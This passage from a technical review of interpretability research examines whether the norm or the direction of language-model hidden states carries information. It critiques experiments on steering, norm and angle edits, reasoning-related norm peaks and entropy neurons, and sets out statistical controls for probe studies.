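| Cosine γ | Perplexity ratio, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.2 | Concept gain, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.2 |
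|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 2.03 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.53 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.65 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 2.34 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

At the strongest setting, raising the norm by 20 per cent reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8. The concept gain varied by at most 2.5 points across the tested norms. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept while the norm controls stability.

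The results at γ = 0.3 and 0.5 support this well, because the gains stayed within 0.7 points of one another. But at γ = 0.7 the gain was small, and it doubled between β = 0.9 and β = 1.2. Perplexity there was more than 80 times normal, so the models were barely producing usable text. When perplexity was less than twice normal, changing the norm altered it by about 4 per cent or less.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a larger norm gives a token more capacity to hold other information alongside the concept. But these models normalise the state before each block, so raising β to 1.2 affects the state's direction in the same way as cutting every later update by a sixth. A larger norm may therefore help by reducing the effect of disruptive updates that strong steering triggers in later blocks.

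The benefit of a larger norm also depends on the kind of steering. Restoring the original norms after adding the same vector to every state hardly changed the results. Adding a fixed vector turns states with large norms less than the others, which may protect outliers such as the first token. Setting every state to the same cosine removes that protection.

### Matching the size of two edits

One way to compare how much norm and direction matter to a model's output is to change each and measure the damage. The comparison is unfair if one change moves the state farther than the other. For example, stretching a state of norm 20 by 1 per cent moves it a distance of 0.2, while turning it by 30 degrees moves it 10.4.

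Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, corrected for this by giving both edits the same displacement δ, the straight-line distance between the old state and the new one. To change only the norm, they multiplied the state by

a = 1 ± δ/‖h‖

and to change only the direction, they turned the state by

θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

towards a random perpendicular direction. With a norm of 20 and a displacement of 5, the first edit multiplies the state by 0.75 or 1.25, and the second turns it by 14.4 degrees.

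Most of their experiments used Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model that uses LayerNorm. They edited all tokens at each layer from 8 to 15, where norms were typically 15 to 25. They measured the model's prediction loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia and its accuracy on 200 sentence pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Without edits, the loss was 4.107 and the accuracy was 89.5 per cent.

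| Displacement δ | Rise in loss, norm edit | Rise in loss, angle edit | Fall in accuracy, norm edit (points) | Fall in accuracy, angle edit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 20.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 33.5 | 12.4 |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 36.0 | 22.1 |

Rotating the hidden states increased the loss far more than rescaling them did, but rescaling did far more damage to subject-verb agreement. Vardhan and Teja infer that direction and norm have partly separate functions, with direction mainly guiding attention and the norm mainly supporting syntactic processing.

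A small norm edit raises the loss only slightly, largely because LayerNorm cancels the scale of the state. *Chaos in reason* (2026) derives the same result for small edits under RMSNorm, which removes the part of a change that lies along the state and divides the rest by the state's scale. A rotation consists almost entirely of the part that RMSNorm does not remove. The result for agreement is surprising, so the design needs a closer look.

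### Random signs, random directions and eight layers

Each norm edit randomly lengthened or shortened the state, and Vardhan and Teja do not say whether the states for both sentences in a pair were changed the same way. If one was lengthened and the other shortened, the edit itself could determine the result of some comparisons.

Suppose the experiment chose once for each sentence, independently, whether to lengthen or shorten its vectors, and that the two edits reduce a sentence's probability by very different amounts. Half of the pairs would then get opposite edits, and the model would be right on about 50 per cent of those. If the edits did no other harm, accuracy would fall from 89.5 to about 69.8 per cent, close to the 69.1 measured at displacement 5. The match may be a coincidence, since the experiment may have made a new choice at every layer, and accuracy fell further at larger displacements.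 Using the same choices for both sentences in a pair would remove the problem, and reporting lengthening and shortening separately would show whether their effects differ.

The rotations were random too, but their effects probably vary less, because a random direction among 1,024 dimensions overlaps with many features, but only slightly. This also limits what they show about direction, since a rotation towards a particular feature, such as grammatical number, might harm agreement much more than a random rotation of the same size. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that targeted rotations could give different results.

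The norm and angle edits are the same size only at the point where they are applied. Eight independent displacements of 5 would add up to about 5√8, or 14. By layer 15, the norm edits had moved states 12.7 away from the unedited ones, and the angle edits had moved them 35.9 away. At the last layer, these distances were 38.9 and 123.8. The network amplifies rotations much more than changes of scale, so part of the difference in loss arises because the edits are no longer the same size. An edit at a single layer would be easier to interpret.

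The largest displacement, 20, can also reverse a state's direction, so the edit no longer changes only the norm. For example, shortening a state of norm 16 by 20 multiplies it by −0.25.

With 200 pairs, an accuracy near 69 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance in the choice of sentences could easily explain the fall of 1.6 points but not the fall of 20.4 points. The five random seeds varied the edits but not the sentences, and all the pairs tested a single grammatical rule, so the result may not extend to syntax in general.

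### Repairing the damage

Vardhan and Teja then tried to trace how each edit causes damage. They ran the model once without edits and saved the outputs of certain components. In a second run, they edited the states with a displacement of 5, replaced those components' outputs with the saved ones, and measured how much of the rise in loss disappeared.

| Saved outputs inserted | Loss recovered, angle edit (%) | Loss recovered, norm edit (%) |
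|---|---|---|
| Attention | 28.4 | 15.2 |
| LayerNorm, layers 8 to 15 | 13.7 | 29.9 |

In Pythia-1.4B, attention repair recovered 23.8 per cent of the damage from angle edits and 2.0 per cent of the damage from norm edits. The paper concludes that angle edits do much of their damage through attention, and that norm edits do part of theirs through LayerNorm. Neither attention repair nor LayerNorm repair recovered more than about 30 per cent of the damage.

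The two repairs overlap, however. In Pythia, attention and feed-forward blocks both read the state through a LayerNorm, so inserting clean LayerNorm outputs also repairs attention in those layers. Yet for angle edits this broader repair recovered less than attention repair alone, possibly because feed-forward blocks normally correct some of the error and cannot respond to it when their inputs are clean. The percentages therefore show that the edits behave differently, but not that norm and direction affect the output through different paths.

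### Models with RMSNorm

The pattern did not hold in every model. In OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, angle edits raised the loss 32.7 times as much as norm edits at displacement 2. But attention repair recovered more of the damage from norm edits (34.4 per cent) than from angle edits (27.0 per cent), the reverse of the result in Pythia. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, norm edits did about five times as much damage as angle edits at small displacements, reversing the main result.

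Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation explains the reversal. That explanation is hard to derive from the formulas, because both types cancel the scale of the state. TinyLlama is also the only RMSNorm model tested, so any other difference between it and Pythia could be responsible.

The size of the hidden states is one such difference. The paper gives typical norms only for Pythia-410M. In an earlier comparison, norms were several times larger in a Pythia model than in a Llama model, and TinyLlama follows the Llama design. If TinyLlama's hidden states had a norm of 1.5, shortening them by 2 would multiply them by −0.33. The "norm edit" would then reverse their direction, the largest rotation possible, which could explain why it did so much damage.

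Expressing each edit as a fraction of the state's norm would avoid this problem. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* recommends the same rule for steering vectors, because a vector of a given size means different things in different models. The rule also matters within the Pythia family. At displacement 2, angle edits raised the loss 23.2 times as much as norm edits in the 410M model and 56.8 times as much in the 1.4B model. The ratio falls as the displacement grows, and a displacement of 2 is a smaller fraction of a larger norm, so a model with larger norms would show a higher ratio even if it responded to changes in norm and direction the same way.

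### Why damage does not show storage

If every hidden state at some layer had a norm of exactly 20, the norm could not carry any information about the text. Halving it would still double the size of all later updates relative to the state, which could ruin the output. Damage from rescaling therefore shows that the computation depends on the state's scale, but does not establish that the norm carries information.

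Vardhan and Teja report that words deeper in the parse tree had slightly longer vectors in Pythia-410M, which they present as evidence that the norm does store something. The correlation between norm and depth was 0.142 (p < 10⁻⁴⁵), but the norm accounted for only 2 per cent of the variance in depth, and a confound such as word type or position could easily produce a relation that weak.

Norm edits reduced the correlation with depth to 0.036, while angle edits reduced it only to 0.126. This drop has been offered as an explanation for the loss of accuracy on agreement. But random changes to any variable weaken its correlations with other variables, so the correlation would have fallen whether or not the model used the norm to represent depth. It would be better evidence if giving a word the typical norm of a deeper word made the model treat it as deeper.

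Their probes for parts of speech also give little evidence that the norm stores this information. With six categories, guessing gives an accuracy of 16.7 per cent. Probes using the direction alone reached 81.6 per cent, almost as much as the 82.3 per cent for the whole state. Probes using the norm alone reached 33 to 40 per cent in the first layers, but only about 19 per cent at layers 8, 12 and 16, which are in and just after the range where rescaling was damaging. Vardhan and Teja reconcile these results by proposing that direction stores the categories while the norm modulates how the model uses them. The damage from rescaling fits that proposal, and it could occur even if the norm encoded no quantity.

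### Angle and the next token

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, come closer to testing whether the norm carries specific content. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions such as which month is four months after May, and tried to change the answer by editing hidden states. One edit replaced a state's direction with the average direction for another month and kept its norm. Another edit kept the direction and replaced the norm with that other month's average.

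Replacing the direction at the last token changed the models' preference between months in roughly the last third of the layers. Replacing the norm did not change it at any layer, either at the last token or at the tokens in the question. This is good evidence that the norm does not determine which month these models choose. But the two edits were not the same size. If the average norms for different months differed by only a few per cent, replacing the norm would have moved the state much less than replacing the direction.

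In early layers, replacing the direction of a token in the question also failed, although adding the difference between the average states for two months worked. Replacing the direction discards the rest of the state, which adding a difference preserves, so this failure does not show that early layers rely on the norm.

Haim and McNamee also compared hidden states with the models' predictions on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. For every pair of passages, they measured the angle and the Euclidean distance between the fourth-to-last tokens' states, and the difference between the predicted probabilities. In late layers, tokens with a smaller angle between their states had more similar predictions. Euclidean distance, which depends on norms as well as angles, showed no stable relation with the predictions. They conclude that norms vary with the token and its context, but that this variation does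 not determine the prediction.

The claim that norms carry context-specific information is inferred from these distances. No probe in the study decodes any property of the context from the norm, and variation unrelated to predictions could also come from word frequency or position.

They suggest that the norm acts like an inverse temperature, so a longer final vector concentrates the predicted probabilities without changing their order. For example, if two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, the first gets 73 per cent of the probability. Doubling the vector doubles the scores and raises this to 88 per cent. However, all three models normalise the hidden state before computing the scores, so the norm of the residual stream does not have this effect.

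## Reasoning effort and confidence

The norm of a hidden state could vary with how a model works towards an answer, even if it carries little information about the content of a text. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that the norm signals how intensely a model is reasoning. Their experiments show that tokens with large norms in late layers matter for the answer, but not that the norm measures reasoning in particular. There is stronger evidence for a link between norm and confidence, since certain neurons lower a model's confidence by lengthening the hidden state in directions that the output layer ignores.

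### Reasoning features in late layers

Zhang and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, first needed a measure of reasoning that did not depend on the norm. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe a hidden state h by a long list of feature activations z_i and then rebuild the state from them:

z_i = max(0, w_i · h + b_i), ĥ = Σ z_i d_i

The vector w_i and the number b_i determine when feature i becomes active, and d_i is the vector that feature i contributes to the copy ĥ. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises the sum of the activations, so only a few features are active in any one state.

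Each layer had its own autoencoder, trained on the model's hidden states for questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The model answered each question twice, once with written-out reasoning and once directly. Features counted as reasoning features if their average activation rose the most from the direct answer to the reasoned one.

In Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the top five reasoning features stayed fairly weak through the first three quarters of the layers and then strengthened sharply. The average norm followed almost the same curve. In two Llama models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, both the features and the norm rose only in the last few layers. At the same layer, the norm was also larger during reasoned answers than during direct ones.

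The strongest version of the claim is that anyone can measure a model's reasoning intensity from its norms without training a probe, and can improve its answers by adding computation where the norm peaks.

### What the theorem allows

A simple bound on any single feature follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which states that w · h is at most ‖w‖ ‖h‖. Therefore

z = max(0, w · h + b) ≤ max(0, ‖w‖ ‖h‖ + b)

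A larger norm raises this ceiling for every feature, whether it responds to reasoning, French or colour names, but the feature's activation need not rise too. Suppose w = (0, 1) and b = 0. When the state changes from (5, 0) to (10, 0), the norm and the ceiling double, but the activation stays at 0. When the state changes from (5, 0) to (0, 5), the activation rises from 0 to 5, but the norm stays the same.

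Zhang and colleagues prove a stronger result, which also gives a lower limit, but it needs further assumptions. They average the hidden states over each response and assume that the average for a reasoned answer is h_base + h_reasoning, while the average for a direct answer is close to h_base alone. If the two components are nearly perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖h̄_think‖² − ‖h̄_non‖² ≈ ‖h_reasoning‖²

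Let S be the total rise in the activations of the reasoning features, and k the number of these features that are active. If their vectors d_i are also nearly perpendicular and have length 1, then

‖h_reasoning‖ ≤ S ≤ √k ‖h_reasoning‖

The upper limit again comes from Cauchy-Schwarz. For example, one feature with activation 2 and four features with activation 1 both produce a component of length 2, but S is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

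The theorem's result depends mostly on its assumptions, including that reasoning adds a component perpendicular to the base. Any such component lengthens the state, so the same proof would apply to answers in French if French added one. Under these assumptions, reasoning would lengthen the average state, but the theorem does not show that a long state contains reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues checked the assumptions in Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The base component had a length of about 186 and the reasoning component about 117, with a cosine of only 0.057 between them, so reasoning would lengthen the average state by about a fifth. However, the autoencoders' average error was 8.7 per cent, and the full theorem subtracts an allowance for this error before taking the square root. If the 8.7 per cent is a share of the state's length, the allowance is about 16,800. This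 is more than the difference in squared lengths, which is about 16,100, so the theorem would give no lower limit.

The theorem also concerns the norm of a state averaged over tokens, which depends partly on how closely the tokens' directions agree. The interventions change the norms of individual tokens, which the theorem does not directly cover.

### Correlations and possible confounds

The table gives the Spearman correlations of the norm with the reasoning features and with output entropy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token gets all the probability. Zhang and colleagues use entropy as a second sign of reasoning because it tends to be high where several continuations are plausible.

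| Model | Norm and reasoning features, all layers | Norm and output entropy, last quarter of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The first set of correlations is weak evidence because it combines layers, and both measures rise with depth. The entropy of the prediction at each intermediate layer also correlated with the reasoning features, at −0.62 to −0.72, so the norm is not the only measure that correlates fairly strongly with them.

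Depth alone cannot produce the correlation with output entropy, because a token's final entropy is the same whichever layer the norm is measured in. The type of token could produce it, since words such as "if", "then", "so" and "but" often had large norms in late layers of Qwen3-8B, and many different continuations can follow them.

| Possible confound | What Zhang and colleagues report |
|---|---|
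| Layer | Reasoned answers have larger norms than direct ones within the same layer, but the correlation with reasoning features combines layers |
| Token type | No matching of words; the large norms in late layers often belong to connecting words |
| Position | At one layer of Qwen3-8B, norms stay higher throughout reasoned answers; the correlations do not hold position fixed |
| Problem length | Harder problems have larger total norms, mainly because the answers are longer |

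They found that the total norm was two to three times as large on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as on school mathematics problems. The ratio of the norm at the last layer to the norm at the first was also highest on AIME and GPQA. This ratio is better evidence that difficulty matters, because it depends less on length than the total norm does.

Individual peaks, however, were largest on the school problems, GSM8K and GSM-Plus, though they were also rarest there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the norm is not a complete or one-dimensional measure of reasoning. They also accept that a token can have a large norm for reasons unrelated to the features they selected.

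### Shrinking the longest states

To test whether long states matter for the answer, Zhang and colleagues multiplied them by 0.1 in the last quarter of the layers. For comparison, they shrank the states of the same proportion of tokens chosen at random. The table shows the percentage accuracy when they shrank the states of 1 per cent of tokens at each of these layers.

| Model and benchmark | No edit | Longest states | Random states |
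|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 90.0 | 24.9 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 96.1 | 86.1 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA | 58.8 | 11.4 | 46.8 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B, GPQA | 50.5 | 47.6 | 48.6 |
| R1-distilled Llama-70B, GPQA | 66.9 | 56.9 | 62.5 |

Shrinking the longest states did more damage in every row, so the norm identifies tokens important for the answer. But the damage went beyond reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent, and a score of 11.4 per cent suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

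The same problem appears in one of the paper's examples, in which the model has to find the total amount of money shared by three friends. When the researchers shrank 271 of 2,048 tokens at random, the model wrote many garbled words but still reached the right answer, $120. When they shrank 91 tokens with large norms, its text broke down into fragments.

Output entropy could also explain the difference. A small disturbance is more likely to change the next word when several continuations are almost equally probable, and tokens with large norms tend to occur in such places. The norm could therefore correlate with how easily the next word changes, even if the model never uses it as a measure of effort. A better comparison would be to shrink the norms of random tokens with the same entropy and word type.

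Like any edit that shrinks the state, this one also makes later updates larger relative to the state, here by a factor of ten. If the state contains one of the spikes that late blocks normally cancel, the cancellation overshoots. For example, a spike of 1,000 becomes 100, and a later block that adds −1,000 leaves −900.

### Adding computation at the peaks

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve answers with three methods. The first two act on peaks, which are norms unusually far above the others in the same response. The first runs the layer again on the state at a peak. The second adds an earlier state that has a large norm and points in a similar direction. The third generates several answers and selects the one with the highest score based on norms. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-4B.

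| Method | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 95.4 | 67.9 | 28.8 |
| Run the layer again | 70.0 | 95.5 | 71.7 | 25.2 |
| Add a similar long state | 66.7 | 96.7 | 71.2 | 25.2 |
| Select an answer by norm | 66.7 | 96.2 | 71.4 | 26.8 |

Across models and reasoning benchmarks, the average relative gain was 4.51 per cent, and 9.13 per cent on the hardest problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 10 percentage points means three more problems solved, although the paper averages eight runs. Scores fell on NQ-Open, a benchmark of factual questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the methods make a model overthink when it only needs to recall a fact.

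The score on AIME 2024 seems to depend on which signal is used for steering. Using entropy or token probability instead of the norm lowered it to 56.7, while using the autoencoder features raised it to 65.0. The methods were also sensitive to their settings. Rerunning the layer up to eight times reduced the score to 36.7, and using a fixed threshold for peaks reduced it to 23.3.

These gains support using the norm to choose where to intervene. They do not show that a larger norm improves reasoning, because running a layer again or adding another state also changes the representation's direction. The selection method also favors longer answers when its score is a sum over tokens. But a length-corrected score did equally well on AIME 2024, so length alone probably does not explain the gain.

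### Norm and confidence as separate measures

Zhang and colleagues suggest that tokens critical to a correct continuation need larger norms because larger norms separate the scores of the possible next tokens more sharply. Yet they found larger norms where entropy was higher, meaning the model was less confident. The final normalisation layer also prevents the norm from directly affecting the scores.

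*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) treats norm and confidence as separate measures. It reports both for four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters as they answered the questions in TruthfulQA, and describes entropy and the movement of hidden states as "partially coupled but structurally distinct". The models differed greatly in confidence, with a distilled DeepSeek model giving its chosen tokens an average probability of 0.970 and Gemma 0.806.

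Average answer length ranged from 26 tokens for the DeepSeek model to 431 for Qwen. If every token had the same norm, the total norm summed over an answer would be about 17 times as large for Qwen, regardless of its confidence. Raw norms also differ between architectures, so comparing these four models cannot isolate a relation between norm and confidence.

*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) compared the norm with curvature in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. Curvature is the angle between successive steps as the hidden state moves from one token to the next. Its correlation with next-token entropy peaked at about 0.15 in the middle layers. The norm's relation with entropy was weaker or appeared only in later layers.

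This comparison puts the norm at a disadvantage because King and colleagues' norm measure averages over only the three tokens before the current one, while their curvature measure includes the current token, whose state produces the prediction. Their result is therefore modest evidence against the norm as a signal of confidence. The correlations from the last quarter of the layers in Qwen and Llama are compatible with a relation between norm and confidence that appears late in the network.

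King and colleagues also tested curvature with an intervention. Small edits that changed the curvature along the state's own path changed the entropy in a consistent way, while edits in random directions did not. King and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on the norm.

### Neurons that reduce confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains one way the norm can affect confidence. The output layer multiplies the normalised state by a matrix to give each possible next token a score, called a logit. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the state have almost no effect on the logits. Some neurons, called entropy neurons, in the last feed-forward block write almost entirely into these directions.

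Let a be the part of the state that the output layer reads and n the part that it ignores. With RMSNorm, leaving out the learned scaling, the logits are

logits = √d · W a / √(‖a‖² + ‖n‖²)

where W is the output matrix. Increasing n leaves W a unchanged but raises the divisor, so all the logits shrink by the same factor. Their order stays the same, and the probabilities become more even.

For example, suppose the state has three entries and normalisation scales it to length 5. The output layer then uses the first two scaled entries as the logits of two tokens and ignores the third.

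| State | Norm | Logits after normalisation | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 4, 3 | 73% |
| (4, 3, 12) | 13 | 1.54, 1.15 | 59% |
| (10.4, 7.8, 0) | 13 | 4, 3 | 73% |
| (12, 5, 0) | 13 | 4.62, 1.92 | 94% |

Adding 12 to the ignored entry lowers the probability from 73 to 59 per cent. But the last three states all have norm 13, and their probabilities range from 59 to 94 per cent. Confidence therefore can't be determined from the norm alone. It depends on how much of the norm lies in the ignored directions and how strongly the rest favours one token over the other.

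To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues held a neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, both normally and with LayerNorm's divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, so these neurons work largely by changing the divisor. The reduction was about 80 per cent in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma.

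Baroni and colleagues later confirmed that these neurons are inactive in the GPT-2 models they had retrained without LayerNorm. The mechanism predicts this result, because the neurons cannot shrink the logits when the divisor is constant.

In GPT-2 Small, the strongest entropy neuron slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right, but prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also gave the model 100 tokens of text, then repeated them. During the repetition, the model became much more confident and the neuron became more active. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average over the first 100 tokens, entropy fell by up to 70 per cent, which shows that the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence.

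Repeated text also shows why a correlation between norm and entropy can mislead. The neuron increases the state's norm and raises entropy, but it does so where entropy is already low. Across tokens, a larger contribution from the neuron can therefore go with lower entropy.

Entropy neurons might explain part of the positive correlation that Zhang and colleagues found between late-layer norms and entropy, though Stolfo and colleagues studied only neurons in the last layer. To test this, one could measure how much of each state's norm lies in the ignored directions and hold that amount fixed. The correlation should then weaken if these neurons contribute to it.

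## Controls that separate a quantity from what varies with it

When a norm correlates with a quantity, taking seven steps in order can rule out most explanations other than encoding. The first six test whether the norm carries information that has no simpler explanation, and the seventh tests whether the network uses that information.

### 1. Fix the measurement in advance

A researcher who tries enough layers, tokens and origins will find a correlation somewhere by luck. To prevent this, the researcher should write down which vector, layer, token and origin to use before looking at the quantity. In Gemma-3-12b, for example, including the outlier first token reversed the sign of a result.

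Researchers often don't know the right layer beforehand, but they can choose it using part of the data as long as they test it on different data. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, followed this rule when they tuned linear probes on two language models. They split the questions into five groups and chose the settings for each test group using only the other four. They also kept all hidden states from one question in the same group, because states from the same answer resemble one another. A study with 25 prompts about each star would likewise keep all 25 in the same group.

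An analysis plan that fixes the layer in advance can miss a real encoding of magnitude at another layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in the field, excludes exploratory work from its recommendations because exploration is meant to generate hypotheses. A correlation found during exploration needs a second test on new objects or another model.

### 2. Compare the spread of norms with chance

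Norms vary even when they encode nothing. Suppose the d entries of a vector are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance σ². The squared norm then has mean dσ² and variance 2dσ⁴, so its relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) is √(2/d). Taking the square root of a number roughly halves a small relative spread, which gives, for the norm,

relative spread ≈ 1/√(2d)

| Number of entries d | 3 | 8 | 768 | 4,096 |
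|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the norm by chance | 41% | 25% | 2.6% | 1.1% |

Norms in trained models usually vary more than this. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 4,096 entries per state, Aparin and Gaintseva measured spreads at the last prompt token of 5.2 per cent for biomedical questions and 13.2 per cent for news articles. But the entries of a real hidden state are correlated, which raises the level expected by chance. If the states vary along perpendicular directions with variances λ_k, the d in the formula becomes

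d_eff = (Σ λ_k)² / Σ λ_k²

Gaussian states with a d_eff of 78 would show an 8 per cent spread in their norms even if the norms encoded nothing. The formula behind this figure assumes that the states average to zero. A safer comparison is to draw random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the model's states and measure the spread of their norms.

Controls are needed because the norm can vary without encoding a quantity. Gemma-2-9B-it's norms varied the most, for example, but did not indicate sentiment, toxicity or truth. A norm that varies by only 1 per cent could still track a quantity exactly, so a small spread doesn't rule out encoding.

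### 3. Test within types before pooling

Take eight imaginary places, two at each level of population.

| Type | Population | Norms of the two places |
|---|---|---|
| City | 10,000 | 10 and 12 |
| City | 100,000 | 10 and 12 |
| Country | 10 million | 16 and 18 |
| Country | 100 million | 16 and 18 |

The norm has zero correlation with population among the cities and among the countries, but across all eight places it correlates with the logarithm of population at 0.90. A norm that only separates countries from cities would therefore appear to encode population. On the map of the night sky, object type was the only variable robustly related to the radius.

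Mehrafarin and Konstas found a real example of this error. They copied hidden states from a model's written-out solution into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and trained probes to predict which states would produce the right answer. Across 25 tasks, the probes for Qwen 2.5 7B did worse on tasks where more of the copied states produced the right answer (correlation −0.57, p = 0.003). But the six tasks with only two possible answers had high success rates and weak probes. Without those tasks, the correlation was −0.14 (p = 0.57).

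The prompt's wording can also introduce a type. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that, in Mistral Large 2, the three prompts containing the word "constellation" or "star" produced hidden states that grouped with that type, whatever object the prompt named. The wording should therefore be the same for every object in a comparison.

Splitting the data leaves fewer objects and a narrower range of values in each group, so a real relation becomes harder to detect. It can also remove part of the relation under test. For example, giant and dwarf stars differ in size by definition, so testing within each type discards most of the variation in size.

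### 4. Adjust for frequency, length, position and predictability

Splitting into types doesn't work as neatly for confounds that vary by degree, such as word frequency. A partial correlation removes the linear effect of a confound z from both the norm x and the quantity y, then correlates what remains:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose radius correlates with brightness at 0.30 and with name frequency at 0.50, and brightness correlates with name frequency at 0.60. The numerator of the partial correlation between radius and brightness, controlling for name frequency, is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. Name frequency would account for their whole correlation.

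The same method can control for text length, token position and predictability. In the responses to speech sounds, predictability could have produced the entire decline with position. A fitted radius also needs correcting for decoding error, because least squares pulls poorly decoded objects towards the centre.

The adjustment removes only as much of a confound as the researcher has measured. Suppose half the variance in the frequency measure is noise. Its correlations with radius and brightness then fall by a factor of √0.5, to 0.35 and 0.42. The numerator of the partial correlation becomes 0.30 − 0.15, so the partial correlation is 0.18 instead of zero. Collecting more objects makes this worse, because the spurious correlation would reach p = 0.05 with about 125 objects. The name frequencies in the night-sky study probably have this weakness.

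A second, independent measure of frequency can help, because the correlation between the two measures estimates how much of their variance comes from frequency itself. Here that correlation would be 0.5, and dividing the product 0.35 × 0.42 by 0.5 gives the correct value of 0.30. Editing the training text, as Wilson and Schakel did, controls frequency directly but requires retraining the network.

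Adjusting for frequency can also remove part of the effect of brightness, if bright stars are famous because they are bright. And even when the partial correlation is zero, an observer can still estimate brightness from the radius. With a correlation of 0.30, the radius explains 9 per cent of the variance in brightness, although it adds nothing to an estimate that already uses frequency.

### 5. Test whether the norm adds to the direction

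A norm can pass every earlier test and still add nothing to what the direction already shows. To check, a researcher can train one probe on the direction u, one on the norm r, and one on both, then compare them:

gain from the norm = R²(u and r) − R²(u)

gain from the direction = R²(u and r) − R²(r)

The R² scores for the direction, the norm and both together must come from held-out items, because adding an input to an ordinary least-squares fit never lowers R² on the training data. If the direction alone reaches 0.60, the norm alone 0.25 and both together 0.61, the norm is related to the quantity but adds only 0.01 to the score from the direction alone. A norm measured inside a fitted subspace should be compared with a linear probe on the same subspace. This matters for parse-tree depth, because a norm probe can predict a quantity that is stored along a single direction.

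A gain of zero shows that the norm is redundant, but the norm can still carry the information. Suppose the states for small animals all point one way and have norm 5, while those for large animals point another way and have norm 10. Either the direction or the norm would then predict size perfectly, so using both would not improve the prediction.

A positive gain can also be misleading when there are few items. The direction has thousands of entries and the norm is one number, so with 85 stars the direction probe may fit badly while the norm probe fits well. The norm would then seem to add information that a better direction probe would have found. Reducing the direction to a few components before training the probe makes the comparison fairer.

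### 6. Use random labels and count the tests

A probe with many parameters can succeed by memorising its training data. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table shows the paper's results for the first layer of ELMo, in per cent.

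| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally accurate on the real labels, but the largest could have achieved this mostly by memorising. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

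A linear probe on the norm alone has only a slope and a constant, so it can memorise very little. The control matters more for a norm in a fitted subspace, because the fitted matrix may have a million parameters. For the parse-tree probes, a similar test with randomly generated trees revealed overfitting.

Random labels can also test for a particular confound. In the experiment by Mehrafarin and Konstas, early states in a solution succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. They therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.84 with the real labels and 0.55 with the shuffled ones, so position explained little of the result. A study of norms could likewise shuffle brightness among stars with similar name frequencies.

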